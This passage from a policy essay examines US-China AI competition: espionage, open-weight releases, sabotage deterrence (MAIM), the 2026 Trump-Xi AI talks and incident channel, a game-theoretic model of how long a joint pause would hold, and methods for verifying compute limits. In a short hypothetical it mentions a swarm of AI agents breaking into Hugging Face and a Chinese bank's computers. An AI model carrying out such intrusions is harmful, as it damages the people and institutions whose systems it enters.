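Chinese state media present foreign pressure as a spur to self-reliance. *The 'AI Arms Race' is Unhinged* (Liu and Widder, 2026) compares how officials and internet users in both countries discussed DeepSeek. An article on Xinhua's website said DeepSeek had shattered the "illusion" that chip controls could hold back Chinese AI, and that sanctions only forced Chinese companies to innovate on their own. Engineers on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, also cheered DeepSeek but pointed out that it still depended on Nvidia's software. The official account makes it easier for Beijing to respond to an American project with another drive for self-reliance, and harder for it to make visible concessions.

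### Espionage

The private build-out gives spies many opportunities. American AI companies recruit internationally and rent computing from one another. They also sell access to their models, which lets rivals train their own models on the outputs without stealing anything. In 2024, American prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing the company's AI secrets while secretly working with Chinese companies.

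A public project could vet its staff more strictly, use government security and keep its best models off the market. Forethought expects these measures to make the project's weights harder to steal, but also expects China to try harder to steal them, and perhaps sooner. A very large project might have more people and buildings to protect than the companies it replaced. The government could instead require private laboratories to meet the same security standards, which would provide much of the benefit while alarming Beijing less.

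The Manhattan Project shows that military secrecy can fail. The physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union details of the American plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet test, in August 1949, used a close copy of the design, ending the American monopoly after four years. Even with the design, the Soviet Union had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who stole a finished AI model could run it immediately on suitable chips, so one theft might reduce the American lead far more.

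### Open weights

Chinese companies could undercut American companies by releasing open-weight models. They already give away models that are nearly as good as the best American products, though mostly for commercial reasons. Graylin says Alibaba released its models to attract cloud customers and DeepSeek did so to attract researchers. Brookings reports that Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on platforms such as Hugging Face.

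This could seriously damage a private build-out, which relies on customers and investors. On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value because investors feared that efficient models like DeepSeek's would reduce demand for its chips. But the effect on spending did not last. According to Liu and Widder, American officials responded to DeepSeek by arguing for a faster build-out, and the companies' budgets have grown enormously since.

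Free Chinese models would hardly affect a public American project, because taxpayers would fund it whether or not it had customers. But Forethought points out that a single project would have little commercial reason to sell its best models widely, and foreign customers might turn to Chinese ones. If Beijing thought America was building a weapon, it might want to keep the most capable Chinese models secret rather than let companies publish them.

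### Threats and sabotage

China could also try to stop an American project from succeeding. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose a deterrence theory called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, modelled on the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If a state made an aggressive bid to dominate the world with AI, its rivals would sabotage the project. Knowing this, no state would make the attempt. Sabotage could range from covert cyberattacks to strikes on data centres.

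The theory is an argument against a Manhattan Project, because a government that openly sought a decisive advantage would invite sabotage. It holds only if the rival can see that a project is becoming dangerous, can set it back, and is willing to accept the consequences. The builder must also believe all this and prefer restraint to being attacked. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* stresses a similar assumption, that states can detect progress towards superintelligence in time to prevent it.

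China's decision on whether to sabotage a public American project would depend on how much sabotage reduced the danger. Suppose Beijing saw a 20 percent chance that the project would produce a decisive advantage, and thought sabotage had a 50 percent chance of preventing this. Sabotage would then lower the chance of a decisive American advantage from 20 to 10 percent. It would make sense only if the harm China expected to suffer as a result, including from American retaliation, was less than a tenth of the harm it expected from American dominance.

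If the same 20 percent is instead divided equally among six companies and China can attack only one, an attack with the same chance of success removes less than two percentage points of danger, and the other five companies carry on. A private build-out is therefore a poorer target for sabotage than a public project, although a public project would probably have stronger defences, which would lower the chance of success.

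Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, argue that AI deterrence isn't like nuclear deterrence. A nuclear attack is unmistakable and retaliation comes after it, whereas a country would have to sabotage its rival's AI project early, relying on uncertain intelligence about software. The rival can also rebuild a data centre or resume training from a saved copy. Wildeford and Delaney doubt that either the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when the two are probably only months apart.

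AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies that the most plausible route to dominance is AI research with no human involvement, which could be volatile enough to upset that balance. It adds that no powerful state would trust a rival's promise to use superintelligence peacefully. The first point answers the objection about a narrow gap fairly well, if research can accelerate that much. But such speed would also make detection harder, because a rival might have only weeks to notice the acceleration, agree on what it meant and act.

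Rendall and colleagues doubt that an AI race would lead to a preventive attack, citing a 2025 RAND working paper on the risk by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash. But they think the danger would rise if a rival's best systems were clearly improving themselves very quickly. A project that its own government compared to the Manhattan Project would also look more threatening than a company's new product.

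China could also obstruct American progress by putting pressure on Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. Forethought mentions a blockade as a possible response to centralisation. A blockade would slow private and public projects alike, but it would also disrupt China's own trade and could start a war that both sides want to avoid. Export controls may have slightly reduced what China would lose, since its companies already can't legally buy TSMC's best AI chips.

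### Offers to negotiate

A public project would make some agreements easier. If the American government controlled the only American frontier project, the president could order it to stop, and Chinese negotiators would know whose promise they needed. With a private build-out, the government could sign a treaty but would then have to make several companies obey it, probably through new laws that the companies would lobby against and challenge in court. The White House accord is voluntary, so it does not assure China that the companies would comply.

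Forethought argues, however, that a government that justified its project as a way to beat China might find it politically harder to pause at the crucial moment, even with a comfortable lead. The Manhattan Project began largely out of fear of a German atomic bomb. In late 1944, American investigators found documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany was nowhere near having one, but the work continued, and the United States used the bomb against Japan.

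Leaks from a private build-out help China copy American technology, but they also help it judge how far the companies have got. Beijing would know less about a secret government project and might assume the worst. It would want some way to see what was happening inside the project before bargaining over it.

Strategy exercises offer a little evidence about bargaining. In the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, teams act as leading technology companies and as governments, including those of the United States and China. They decide which AI capabilities to develop and which policies to adopt, and facilitators work out the consequences. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 games over four years. The facilitators found that races tended to make the simulated world less stable, that avoiding catastrophe depended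 heavily on international cooperation, and that cybersecurity was often critical. Players often made agreements but had trouble keeping them robust.

These games are better at revealing options players had overlooked than at predicting what China will do. The findings are the facilitators' observations, not results from a controlled experiment, and the choices someone makes while playing Xi Jinping mostly show what that player thinks Xi would do. The games also did not isolate the effect of public control. To measure it, organisers could run the same scenario many times, with the American effort private in half the games and public in the rest, and recruit players with experience of Chinese government.

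### Races that one side imagined

Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies the risks of AI, who concludes that the account of China as racing for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors probably believe it, and others may be exaggerating the threat. Rendall and colleagues point out that much of the lobbying comes from technology companies, which know more about AI than the public does and gain from policies that favour a race.

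The security dilemma could make the story come true. If American officials acted on the story and China responded with a larger programme, Americans would cite that programme as proof they had been right. Liu and Widder describe a similar cycle in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, and people later treat the results as evidence of the race.

The missile gap is the best-known precedent. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, American intelligence agencies forecast that it could have hundreds of intercontinental missiles within a few years. John F. Kennedy campaigned for president in 1960 on the claim that the United States was falling behind. By September 1961, the agencies had used satellite photographs to cut the official estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, and the true number was probably four. The United States nevertheless built 1,000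 Minuteman missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, and by about 1970 it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

Soviet leaders contributed to American alarm by boasting about missiles they did not have, and Chinese companies that exaggerate their progress to attract investors could mislead Americans in a similar way. The Soviet Union's humiliation in the Cuban missile crisis also gave its leaders another reason to build more missiles. Still, the United States reacted to a missile race that the Soviet Union had not yet joined, and its reaction helped to start a real one.

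Governments have also underestimated their rivals. In September 1949, a few weeks after the Soviet Union had tested an atomic bomb, the CIA thought the Soviets would most probably get one in 1953. Ó hÉigeartaigh may be right about what China is doing now, but its rivals could be underestimating its progress.

The race to the Moon is a closer parallel to a public AI project. Kennedy announced the American goal in May 1961, and the Soviet leadership did not formally approve a plan to land a cosmonaut until August 1964. Soviet design bureaus then fought each other over resources, and the Soviet Moon rocket failed in all four of its test flights. For years afterwards, Soviet officials denied that they had been racing. Graylin recommends the Space Race as a healthier model than an arms race because it produced many useful inventions. The Space Race also shows that a public American programme can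 lead a rival to try to match it in secret, though the rival may take several years to commit.

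## What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

In 2026 Trump and Xi agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents, but neither government has published definitions or a way to check compliance. Agreeing on how to warn each other about accidents is easier than agreeing to slow AI development together. Neither government has publicly proposed a joint slowdown, so their talks can't show directly whether China would agree to one.

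### The talks of 2024

According to Fudan University, Joe Biden and Xi agreed in San Francisco in November 2023 to start an official dialogue on AI, and the first round took place in Geneva in May 2024. The delegations were poorly matched. Washington sent technical experts led by Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra, then at the White House and now at Anthropic, while Beijing sent political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*.

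The two governments also seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* suggests that China saw them largely as a way to stabilise relations, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while the United States wanted to manage the risks of a security technology. China suspended those climate talks in August 2022, after House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. It could drop an AI dialogue for similar reasons, perhaps when the two countries needed it most.

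In Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement provided for no inspections and probably required neither side to give up much, but both governments included it in their own records of the meeting. The official AI dialogue then lapsed. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University found it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without one (*Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, 2026).

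### Beijing in May

When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, only China announced a result on AI. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that Guo Jiakun, the foreign ministry spokesman, said on 19 May that the two presidents had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed to a dialogue between their governments. The White House's fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers 200 Boeing aircraft, beef, poultry and rare earths but does not mention AI.

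The dialogue went ahead in September, so the omission probably reflects what Trump wanted to publicize more than what he had agreed to. He still had little to publicize, since the leaders had discussed guardrails but signed nothing, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*.

### Washington in September

The first round of the AI dialogue took place during the eighth round of trade negotiations, shortly before Xi's state visit, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Holding it during trade talks helps because they bring senior officials together often, but it also means a dispute over either tariffs or AI safety could interrupt work on the other.

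After the summit of 23–25 September, both governments published nearly identical lists of results. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh. The two sides would hold a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits, meet again in November and establish a channel for AI incidents. The White House text, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), contains the same commitments but calls the technology "Super Intelligence" and says the next exchange will take place "by" November. China's list uses "AI" throughout, although Xi had supposedly accepted Trump's term.

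Neither list covers how the channel would work. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would count and what each side would have to tell the other. Two months later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (2026) reported that public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

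These details would matter in an emergency. Suppose a swarm of American AI agents, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, got into a Chinese bank's computers. A quick call from Washington might persuade Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. But American officials could make that call only if the company running the agents had told them what happened, and the call might reveal how capable an unreleased model had become. Each government would therefore have a reason to call late or not at all.

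Communication in a crisis also depends on the other side answering. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. In September the two militaries had not yet finished a memorandum on crisis communication, but agreed to conclude it "as soon as possible".

### Shenzhen in November

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he hoped the two governments would use the Shenzhen meeting to share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that there was no commitment to slow AI development.

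Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November. They agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), and Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it. In News Made Clear's *Trump says he and Xi want to work together on AI safety* (2026), Trump says only that the two leaders want to work together on safety rules, which is much weaker than agreeing on them.

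The next day, Bessent told CNBC about a military pledge, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. His descriptions of it varied. He first said the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions, and later that no major operation should begin without a person involved.

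*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. If people must take part in every military decision an AI makes, a ship could not let an AI shoot down incoming missiles by itself. If the pledge covers only the start of major operations, a general could approve an attack and let AI choose every target. Under any interpretation, both countries could go on building more capable models as fast as they liked.

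China's record of the meeting is much shorter. In Xinhua's report, Xiong's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". Trump calls for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence". The report mentions neither guardrails nor a military pledge. Such reports are selective, so Xi may have agreed to both, but China can more easily interpret or drop a promise it hasn't published.

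| Undertaking | Where it is recorded | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Human control over nuclear use (2024) | Both governments' records | What counts as control |
| AI dialogue | Both governments' September lists | Agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments' September lists | Which incidents count, who answers, what follows |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Press reports, but not Xinhua's account | What they are and which systems they cover |
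| People in military decisions | Bessent's interview, but not Xinhua's account | "Major" and "involved" |

Outsiders can at least see whether the dialogue meets. The two governments have published no means of checking any of the other undertakings.

### Global rules and China's proposed organisation

On the day he met Xi, Trump told the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen that the United States opposed global regulation of AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). He warned that regulation could hamper innovation, Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026) reports. Trump could still agree on guardrails with China while refusing rules written by many countries, but his position makes those guardrails less likely to restrict what American companies build.

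Xi sounded more cautious, but his line about human control repeated an idea from the Global AI Governance Initiative, which he launched in October 2023. That document also calls for testing AI according to its level of risk, gives the United Nations a central role, and opposes exclusive groups and technological barriers. In July 2025, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organisation, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. It would help governments coordinate their AI rules and technical standards, and give developing countries more access to the technology.

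China's proposals would give it a leading role in writing the rules, and they appeal to countries that fear an American monopoly. None would require a cap on the capability of frontier models, so a country could support them all and keep racing. An organisation devoted to sharing AI might speed up its spread, but it could also give many governments a place to negotiate limits if Washington and Beijing ever wanted them.

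The Trump administration objects to the whole approach. In September 2025, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected all efforts by international bodies to assert centralised control over AI. American officials also suspect that a Chinese-led body would spread Chinese standards and influence. Such a body was the immediate target of the draft State Department letter to Pax Silica members.

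The United States has not always held to these objections. In the UN General Assembly in 2024, when Biden was president, China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI, and the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries use the technology. The resolutions were not binding, which made them easier for both countries to support.

### First steps or a safer race

Optimists can point to the Cold War, when the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a hotline in June 1963, eight months after the Cuban missile crisis, and signed a treaty banning most nuclear tests that August. Analysts told CBS News after the September summit that its working groups mattered because they could stop disputes from escalating. Officials who meet regularly also learn whom to call and which promises the other side keeps, which they would need to know to negotiate a limit. There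 has also been some movement on AI, which was missing from the American list in May, took up two items in September and, by Bessent's account, had extended to military decisions by November.

The test ban came quickly because both sides already wanted it and could detect most tests from a distance. The first limits on missile numbers took until 1972, and by then the Soviet arsenal had grown enormously. If AI followed the same timetable, the first limits on frontier models would arrive in 2035, five years after superintelligence arrives in the AI Futures Project's scenario with no agreement.

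A less hopeful reading is that both governments want fewer accidents so that they can compete more safely. Washington tightened its chip rules three days before the Shenzhen meeting. Bessent told CNBC that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Former American officials have defended the dialogue partly because it would give Washington insight into Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). On the Chinese side, the *Qiushi* article published that week also proposed ways to manage AI's dangers but no slowdown.

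The second reading fits the record better so far, because nothing the two governments have agreed would slow their AI development. Both readings can be true, as in the Cold War, when the superpowers had a hotline and an arms race at the same time. But if the channel reduces the risk that an AI accident starts a war, it also makes racing a little less frightening, which could weaken one motive for slowing down.

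Washington's record gives at least as much reason to doubt that it would join a slowdown as Beijing's does. Xi has repeatedly asked for coordination on safety, but the country that is behind gives up little by asking, and he has not offered to limit Chinese models. Trump has publicly rejected global rules, and when he agreed to the incident channel in September, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

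### The Miami meeting

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Trade may take up most of their time, because they have not completed their tariff cuts and Ng reports that the trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027. If they barely mention AI, as the American fact sheet did in May, that would not prove the talks had failed.

A published text would reveal more. If China published in its own words the military pledge that Bessent described, others could hold Beijing to it. The September promise would become a working channel if the two governments agreed on what counts as an AI incident and each named an office to report one. It would also be informative if both governments gave an account of the round they had promised for November, including who attended and whether they compared methods of testing models.

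None of this would slow AI development. A slowdown would require one president to offer to limit his own country's models if the other did the same, and Washington would probably have to say what would happen to its chip controls in return.

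## Whether a slowdown would last and could be checked

Trump and Xi have agreed to talk about AI accidents, but neither government could yet prove that the other had stopped training a model. If they agreed to a pause, each would have to detect cheating while it still had time to respond. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has estimated how long that time might be and explained why it would shrink. Because his estimates rest on assumed numbers, they are more useful for learning what strengthens an agreement than for predicting how many months one would last.

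### How long a paused leader stays ahead

Gan measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate the engineering work of building AI, to 1, where it surpasses human scientists in every field. If the leader's capability is *L* and the follower's is *B*, the follower advances at the speed

d*B*/d*t* = *a* × e^(*γt*) × *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) + *δ* × (*L* − *B*).

Everything before the plus sign describes the follower's own research. The constant *a* is the starting speed of research for a country at 0 on the scale. The term e^(*γt*) is the growth in research capacity as the country installs more chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months but that quadrupling it only doubles the pace of research, so capacity doubles once a year. The ratio *φ*(*B*)/*φ*(0) is how much researchers' own AI speeds up their work. It makes research ten times as fast at 1 on the scale as at 0.

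The last term is diffusion, the knowledge that reaches the follower from the leader. Each month it closes a fraction *δ* of the gap, about 10.6 percent in Gan's main example. Diffusion therefore weakens as the follower catches up and stops when the gap is zero.

This is why catching up can take longer than the lag. Suppose a follower is six months, or six units, behind and gains one unit a month, 0.8 by learning from the leader and 0.2 by its own research. If the leader stops, the follower closes the first half of the gap in just under four months. By then it has less left to learn from the leader, so the second half takes more than eight months, and catching up takes about 12 months in total.

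In Gan's main example, a follower six months behind draws 81 percent of its initial progress from the leader and needs 12 months to catch up. Nobody has measured the 81 percent. Gan derived it by taking the lag and the catch-up time from the AI Futures Project's judgments and calculating how much diffusion would be consistent with both. A follower that kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, and one that also had as much compute as the leader would need only 4.4. The dispute over distillation is therefore also relevant to how long America could safely stop.

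### Why an agreement runs out of time

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same. Gan assumes that each country gets 2.5 points if both pause and 1.0 if both race, so each gains 1.5 points from a joint pause. Of this, 0.9 comes from the lower risk of catastrophe and 0.6 from money saved on development. But a country that advances in secret gets 3.2 if its rival doesn't respond in time, so without monitoring the two countries face a prisoner's dilemma.

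If inspectors catch the cheating country in time, the other country resumes racing and the cheater gets only 1.0, the payoff from a race. With these numbers, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of getting caught in time reaches 32 percent.

Inspectors have less time to discover a secret project the later it starts, because both countries keep installing chips during the pause and a later project has more of them. The time the follower would need to catch up falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 after one year and 5.7 after two. To keep the chance of discovery at 32 percent, inspectors have to search harder, which places a greater burden on each country. Once that burden exceeds the 1.5 points a country gains from the pause, the country would rather race. In the main example this happens at month 18.9, when the catch-up time drops below 6.9 months.

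| Change to the main example | Last month in which both countries would still cooperate |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and can prove it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer, and so more valuable, without increasing the gain from cheating. The example stops at month 31.8 because Gan assumes a three-year pause, and a side that began cheating later would not overtake the leader before the leader restarted on schedule.

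A 32 percent chance of being caught may deter a government that weighs the risks of cheating, but it would not reassure one that fears others will cheat, because a cheater would go undetected 68 percent of the time. Reducing that chance to 10 percent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring. Using Gan's figures, each country would lose about 5.2 points to monitoring and gain 1.5 from the pause.

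### Which assumptions matter most

Of the inputs Gan varied one at a time, compute growth and the cost of monitoring affected the date most. He takes compute growth as given, but governments could limit it. If nobody installed new chips during the pause, compute growth would no longer bring the date closer.

The stakes are just as uncertain, and Gan says no evidence guides his figures for them. His game also uses lower risks than the rest of his model, in which a full-speed race between the two countries has an 80 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. With those higher risks, cooperation in the game works only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather let the other country cheat and get ahead than restart, so its threat to restart would not be credible. With a much lower risk, the pause is worth too little to justify the monitoring,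 and cooperation ends almost immediately.

Gan also assumes that a follower that cheats gains something important by overtaking a leader that has paused. But in his simulation, the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the scale first. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if it can use its temporary lead, for instance to disable the leader's military networks. If a short lead is unlikely to be decisive, an agreement should last longer than Gan's dates suggest.

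### Domestic rules that can raise global risk

Gan also simulated rules that the leader might impose on its own companies while the follower raced. One slowed development just enough to keep the monthly danger below a fixed level. Another made researchers use an AI model from some months earlier. The leader's own chance of causing a catastrophe fell from 75 percent to 65 percent under the first rule and 68 percent under the second, but the danger to the world rose under both.

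| What the leader does | Global risk if danger ends when the first country finishes | Global risk if both countries must finish |
|---|---|---|
| Races | 80% | 99% |
| Sets a ceiling on monthly risk | 97% | 99% |
| Makes researchers use older AI | 87% | 97% |
| Puts 5% of compute into capability research and 25% into safety throughout | 41% | 86% |
| Pauses for 12 months and does safety research | 29% | 94% |

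The first two rules slow the leader mainly near the top of the scale, where AI is most dangerous. The leader stays there while a less careful follower catches up, so the world has two very dangerous programmes instead of one. Spreading the delay over the whole period works better.

The increase appears only in the middle column, where Gan assumes that the first country to finish makes the other one safe, perhaps by using its AI for defence. Without that assumption, the two rules leave the risk about the same, and most of the leader's other options reduce it much less, because the follower still has to pass through the dangerous stage. The most effective of those options cuts the risk from 99 to 67 percent by putting only 0.85 percent of compute into capability research and 25 percent into safety, which keeps the leader barely ahead. Amodei's plan to slow American companies while China continues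 would face the same problem, though he hopes export controls would slow China too.

### What inspectors would check

A pause would begin with each country declaring its AI chips and where they are. Inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras so that nobody could remove any unseen. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), these inspections could start immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

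Other inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, expect this to work because so few companies are involved. Only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, for example, and TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins the memory to the processor. MIRI's draft treaty would also cap chip production, which would slow Gan's clock.

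Inspectors would then have to find out what the chips were doing, since most proposals allow companies to keep running existing models. Under *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's draft, inspectors could limit how fast data moves between chips. Chips training a large model exchange far more data than chips answering customers' questions, so a limit can prevent training while existing models keep running. Inspectors would also rerun some of the work companies declared, to see whether they got the same results.

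They could audit a permitted training run in a similar way. The developer would save copies of the model's weights at regular intervals, with a record of the data used in between. An inspector would pick one interval at random, repeat that part of the training on a computer both countries trusted, and check that the result matched the next saved copy. In theory, a developer that had secretly trained something else could not produce matching records.

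All this access could help spies. In Gan's model, the cost of monitoring includes only the resources it uses, not the secrets a country might lose. A government that feared espionage might refuse inspections even if that cost were low.

### What works in 2026

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rated 20 ways of monitoring or controlling AI chips and found that those a treaty most needs are the least developed:

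| Method | Readiness | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Visiting data centres | Ready | Takes many people and isn't continuous |
| Measuring electricity use | Ready for rough estimates | Can't tell AI training from other heavy computing |
| Locating chips by timing their signals | Nearly ready | A determined state might fake the signals |
| Auditing training from saved weights | Needs research | No secure and efficient method yet |
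| Counting operations on the chip | Needs research | No working prototype |

Software can already recognise AI training from power and network use with 95 percent accuracy, but researchers have not systematically tested it against people trying to disguise their work. Ansari cites an estimate that building meters into chips would take 18 months to four years and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely.

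Astral Codex Ten estimates a shorter time, one to two years, for the equipment Plan A needs. Both estimates could be right if inspectors began with devices outside the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a device that would record a data centre's traffic for later checking, but it exists only as a schematic design so far. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, describes the engineers working on such technology as a small group.

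If two governments wanted to stop now, they would probably have to shut data centres down and rely on inspectors and satellites, writes David (in Somerville) (2026), who admits to not being an expert, in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A*. Koopmanschap and Barten also treat a complete shutdown as the dependable last resort, because once chips are in monitored buildings, an operator can cut the power to a whole building's chips from a single point. But more than a billion people use AI, and few governments would switch it off to reassure a rival. Better verification equipment would let most data centres stay open. IFP, an American think tank, recommends that Washington use its AI dialogue with China to prepare ways of checking an agreement, although neither government has said the dialogue will do this.

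### Hidden sites and small training runs

Inspectors can't check a data centre they don't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten think satellites can reliably find sites with at least 10,000 H100s, which use about 10 megawatts and need large cooling towers. A site with 1,000 has the kind of cooling equipment found on hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 fit in a shipping container. If a government is actively hiding a site, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 chips might escape notice. The satellite estimate comes from a single public analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to do better.

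A site too small for satellites to spot could still reach the training limit in MIRI's draft, which bans runs of more than 10^24 operations. If each H100 performed 400 trillion operations a second, a hidden site with 1,000 of them would get there in about a month. The draft would also require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which nobody could find from the air.

Better algorithms make a slowdown harder to check every year, because developers can get the same capability from fewer chips. A treaty would have to keep lowering its limit on computing power, and more and more buildings would hold enough chips to exceed it. Developers can also spread training over several sites. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, though it is unclear whether this method can keep up with frontier models.

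A pause would therefore have to restrict research as well as compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study which found that researchers had developed about half of the new algorithms behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The paper lists 28 ways to check restrictions on research, including rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with scientists, and auditors who work full time inside AI companies, as government inspectors do at American nuclear plants.

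Inspection is easier because many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in large models, so researchers eventually need a bigger and more visible cluster to test them. Scher also estimates that only some tens of thousands of people could advance frontier AI, which is few enough to watch. Watching them will help less as AI does more of the research, because copies of a program are much harder to find than scientists.

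*There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a LessWrong post, argues that inspectors don't have to find everything, because a government that wants to keep its cheating secret may fear even a modest chance of exposure. Gan's figure of 32 percent is consistent with this argument. But the chance has to be real, and for small sites it may be close to zero unless someone who knows about them reports them.

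### Missiles, warships and ozone

Rivals have checked each other's promises before. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), 12 Chinese and Western researchers draw on past cooperation to explore what the two countries could verify. Their collaboration is a small sign that the subject is open for discussion in China, though it commits neither government.

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) recounts that the first limits on nuclear missiles relied on what each side could see from outside, because the Soviet Union long refused to let inspectors in. Satellites could count missile silos. They can also detect heat from a large data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model. Verifying a pause that left data centres running would therefore require inspectors inside them. The United States and the Soviet Union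 accepted something similar only in 1987, when a treaty banning medium-range missiles let each country station inspectors at the gates of one of the other's missile factories.

Good inspections did not make these treaties permanent. The United States left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 because it wanted defences against missile attacks by terrorists and other countries. In 2023 Russia suspended its part in New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range nuclear weapons, and the treaty expired in 2026. Friedman raises this problem with Plan A in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that monitoring can show whether a country is keeping its promise, but can't give it a reason to keep doing so as technology, leaders and relative power change.

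The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is closer to an AI pause in one respect, because it limited the size of warships that nobody had built yet. Several countries evaded the limits. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would leave, and the treaty ended two years later.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, is much more encouraging. Nearly every country joined, and none has left. As with AI chips, only a few companies made most of these chemicals. Members stopped trading them with countries that stayed out, so countries had little to gain by refusing to join, and industry found substitutes. A pause in AI could use a similar trade rule, denying chips to countries that didn't join, but it could not offer a substitute for a more capable model.

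Protecting the ozone layer also allows time to correct mistakes. In 2018, scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, a banned gas, had been rising for several years. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell. The ozone layer could withstand a delay of several years, but in Gan's example the whole response has to happen in less than a year.

### How a pause would end

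Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, looked at how earlier treaties on weapons and the environment end. None of them sets a goal that would end the restrictions once it was met. Most only have terms for an unhappy member to leave.

It is difficult to find a good test for when to end a pause in AI development. A fixed end date is clear, but developers could spend the last months preparing to rush ahead. A long period without accidents might only mean that the restrictions were working, and someone could deliberately cause an accident to prolong the pause. Technical tests can also give false comfort. Finke describes one in which people spent 3,000 hours trying to make an AI system give harmful answers in ten test cases. Nobody succeeded in all ten, but when the challenge was opened to the public, several people did so within five days.

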